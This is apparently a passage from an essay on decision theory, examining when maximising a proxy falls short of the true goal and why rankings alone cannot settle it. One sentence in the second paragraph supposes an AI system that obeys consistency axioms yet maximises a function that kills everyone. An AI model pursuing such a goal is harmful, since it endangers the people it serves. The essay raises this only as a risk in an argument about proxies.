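The first two claims don't need numbers, and the ranking behind the second can be incomplete. The third needs a numerical scale, though its units and zero can be arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, the best outcome is worth 6.64 and the proxy leads to one worth 4.25. Finding and maximising the true goal is therefore worthwhile if doing so uses up less than the difference, 2.39. You can't work this out from a ranking alone.

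Consistency is too weak a standard to replace writing down a function to maximise. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as though she were maximising some function. But Neth points out that the axioms don't restrict which function it is, so an AI system could obey them perfectly and still kill everyone.

A ranking of the options is enough to choose between them when the results are certain. The student can choose five hours of sleep over an all-nighter if she knows which gives the higher score, even if she doesn't know what a point is worth. A ranking is also enough to choose between two uncertain methods if one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of the ranking.

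Otherwise, the sizes of the differences can matter. In the example with a hundred options, choosing the best of ten by the proxy gives an average true value of 81.8, compared with 49.5 for a blind pick. But it also selects the worthless option 10% of the time instead of 1%. If that option is worth −1,000 instead of 0, the ranking of the options stays the same, but the average falls to −18.2 for the proxy and 39.5 for the blind pick, so the blind pick is better. The person choosing only has to judge whether the worst option is worth more or less than about −359, the value at which the two methods are equally good.

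nostalgebraist could reply that any such judgement relies on yet another imperfect standard. But an imperfect standard can still be right about the options in question. If sleep improves the student's exam score, her chances of a job and her life in general, she can know that it is better than an all-nighter without deciding which of these she finally wants. She cannot settle the question of memorising past papers so easily, because it might raise her score and get her the job but leave her unable to do it.
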